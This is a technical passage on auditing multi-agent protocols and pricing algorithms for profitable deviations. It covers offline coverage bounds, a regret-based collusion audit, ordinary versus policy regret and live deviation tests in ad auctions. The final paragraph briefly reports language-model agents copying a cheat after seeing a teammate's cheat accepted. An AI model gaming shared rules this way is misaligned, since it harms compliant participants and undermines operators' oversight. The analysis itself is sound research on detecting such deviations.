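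In a second paper, *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022), Cui and Du showed that unilateral coverage is also enough for games with many players whose interests only partly conflict. The data required grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, observe that the coverage condition is circular when the equilibrium is unknown, because one would have to know the equilibrium to judge whether the logs are good enough to find it. They avoid this in one-step games by defining coverage around a known reference policy. A protocol test also avoids the circularity, because the analyst knows the protocol and can check the logs' coverage around it before estimating anything.

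The number of runs required also depends on how well the logs cover the deviation. Cui and Du measure coverage with a coefficient C, the largest ratio between how often a deviation would produce some state and joint action and how often the logs contain it. The number of runs required is proportional to C. Suppose one agent in the shared service overuses by mistake in 5 per cent of the steps when the service is normal, while the others comply. C is then 20 for constant overuse, because agents have no decision to make during congestion and a single mistake is enough to produce any situation that constant overuse produces. For the three-action deviation, C is 8,000 if each action leads to a state that can't be reached any other way, like the successive digits of a door code, because the final step then appears in only one run in 8,000. Weighting states instead of whole runs helps only when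 different histories lead to the same state. Abe and Kaneko found no advantage from weighting states in rock-paper-scissors, where each state had only one possible history.

Logs of compliant play also omit the other agents' reactions to a violation. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) constructs a three-state game in which the second player chooses whether to enter the third state. Entering is a mistake against a competent opponent, so it never happens in equilibrium. Someone who learns the first player's policy by imitating equilibrium logs therefore doesn't learn how to play in that state, and the second player can enter it and exploit the imitation. For a protocol, the missing state may be the one in which the other agents carry out a punishment. The paper shows that being able to query the expert for its action in any state removes the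 problem. An analyst with access to the deployed agents' models could likewise query them in situations missing from the logs, although this wouldn't show how the environment would respond.

### Auditing a pricing algorithm from its own records

Some pricing algorithms choose prices at random, so their logs already contain small departures. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) presents an audit that uses these departures. For each round, a seller's algorithm logs the price it posted, the demand at that price and the probability it gave to every possible price. The auditor doesn't need the algorithm's source code or other sellers' prices.

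The audit tests whether the seller could have earned more by replacing some of its prices with others. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have raised profit most in those rounds. The seller's calibrated regret is the sum of these gains divided by the number of rounds. Comparing the seller only with the best single price would be too lenient. In one example, a seller that can recognise buyers with low valuations charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else a collusive 0.66. Charging all buyers the same price would not raise its profit, but charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66 would.

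The auditor estimates demand at prices the seller did not post by using importance weighting for a single action. If the seller posted a price with probability 0.05 and demand was 0.4, the estimate for that price in that round is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, and the estimate for every other price is 0. These estimates are far off in any one round but correct on average.

The auditor sets a threshold r and adds a margin for sampling error to the estimated regret. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

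T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²,

where k is the number of price levels, P is the highest price and m is the lowest probability that the algorithm ever gives to a price. With this many rounds, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − alpha, and one whose regret is at least 2r under every plausible production cost fails with the same probability.

An algorithm that doesn't explore enough can add random prices, but they reduce its profit. The table gives the requirement for ten price levels, a highest price of 1, r = 0.05 and alpha = 0.05.

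| Lowest probability of any price | Share of rounds with a random price | Rounds required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 293 million |
| 0.01 | 10% | 6.8 billion |
| 0.001 | 1% | 665 billion |

The first row is of little use because a seller that picks half its prices at random could fail the audit for that reason alone. The last row would be realistic only for a huge online market. The requirement is this large in large part because the proof allows for every round's estimate to be as large as 1/m, although such values are rare. A bound based on the variance, like Bennett's inequality, would grow with 1/m instead of 1/m² and bring the figure in the last row below a billion.

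The original audit fails any seller that never uses some of the prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement by assuming the worst case for unused prices. Demand can't rise when the price rises, so demand at an unused price is at most the demand at the next lower price the seller did use. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible demand. A seller passes if its regret would be low even under these assumptions.

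Passing means only that, for at least one plausible production cost, this record of prices contains no large missed gain. It doesn't certify the algorithm, because a seller could toss a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and would pass whenever the competitive one came up. The result also depends on which costs the auditor considers plausible. In a simulation by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, two Q-learning algorithms settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable equilibrium without collusion had prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

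### When the others would have responded

The audit measures "ordinary" regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by changing its own prices while the other sellers' prices stayed as recorded. Policy regret is how much more the seller would have earned by switching to another policy, after the others had responded to the switch. A deviation test measures policy regret because it holds the other agents' policies fixed, and those policies include how they react.

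The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In the shared service, ordinary regret has the same error as the one-step comparison and rates overuse as better by 0.2 at every step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate have an ordinary regret of 2 per round, yet neither can gain by deviating at a discount factor of 0.8.

Low ordinary regret can be just as misleading. Suppose two tit-for-tat players end up defecting in every round. Defecting is the best action against the recorded defections, so ordinary regret is zero. But if one player switches to cooperating, the other will follow a round later. At the same discount factor, switching yields 0.8 × 15 = 12 and continuing to defect yields 5, so the deviation gain is 7.

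Hartline, Long and Zhang want the stricter verdict on cooperation in price regulation because they regard high prices sustained by the threat of retaliation as collusion, even if those prices are an equilibrium of the repeated game. Algorithms like those in the forced price-cut experiments could therefore fail this audit because the threat keeps prices high. For a protocol that relies on penalties, the same result would be a false alarm, so an audit of ordinary regret is unsuitable for deciding whether such a protocol is stable. Estimating policy regret from logs requires records of deviations long enough to include the other agents' response, and such sequences are rare.

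### Deviating in the live system

Operators can also produce the missing data by making a few agents deviate at random. Advertising auctions suit this because an advertiser takes part in many of them and can vary its bids. Balcan and colleagues estimate the gain from misreporting using samples of bidders' values, but a live test needs only the advertiser's own bids and results. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) credits Lahaie and colleagues with the first such experiment, in 2018. It uses online learning to address how to get a confident answer in the least time, a question they left open.

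In the simplest design, the advertiser bids its true value in some auctions and a fraction of it in others, chosen at random, and compares its average profit from the two kinds of bid. This fails if today's bids affect tomorrow's auctions. Suppose an advertiser with no rivals values each ad space at 1, and the seller sets a minimum price equal to half the advertiser's average past bid. If the advertiser always bids 1, it pays 0.5 and earns 0.5. If it always bids 0.6, it pays 0.3 and earns 0.7. But if it chooses between the two bids at random with equal probability, its average bid is 0.8, it pays 0.4 whichever it bids, and the measured gain from bidding low is zero. To find the true gain of 0.2, it must keep to each bid long enough for the minimum price to adjust.

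Participants in the two groups can also affect each other. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) reports unpredictable bias in simple experiments on advertising markets, partly because all the ads compete for the same spaces. In the shared service, this interference can reverse the result. At a detection probability of 0.5, a constant overuser earns 5.3, which is 0.7 less than the 6.0 it would have earned if everyone had complied. But a compliant agent sharing the service with it earns only 4.2, so comparing the two agents would wrongly suggest that overuse gains 1.1. The control group must therefore consist of separate periods or separate copies of the system with no deviator.

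Much of the harm from testing in a live service falls on the other participants. In the same example, each compliant neighbour loses 1.8 per run when an agent constantly overuses the resource. Ruling out constant overuse at a tolerance of 0.2 took about 3,000 simulated runs per policy. If the same test were run in a live service, nine neighbours would lose 48,600 in total, as much as 8,100 compliant agents earn in a run.

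Testing single lapses harms the neighbours far less. Each neighbour loses about 0.33 per lapse, so over 30 lapses the neighbours lose about 88 in total, instead of 48,600. If the operator detects half of the 30 lapses, then by Hoeffding's inequality the detection probability is above 0.275 with 95 per cent confidence. A single lapse then gains at most 0.02, so by the one-step bound no deviation gains more than 0.2. This assumes, as before, that the operator doesn't treat repeat offenders differently.

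If a system's rules are a program, the analyst can rerun it on logged inputs without affecting anyone. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) took 1,000 logged auctions, multiplied one ad's bid by each of ten factors from 0.2 to 2, and checked whether raising the bid could ever shut the ad out. This kind of replay shows exactly how the program responds to a changed bid, but it measures only ordinary regret because the rivals' bids stay as recorded.

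A live deviation can also do damage that outlasts the experiment. A simulator resets after every run, but a live partner that follows grim trigger will never cooperate again after one test defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, that lowers each player's payoff by 2 in every later round. Language-model agents may instead copy the deviation, as Vaid's agents did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An operator who tests in a live system should therefore keep test deviations out of any record that other agents read, unless the test is meant to measure how they react to that record.
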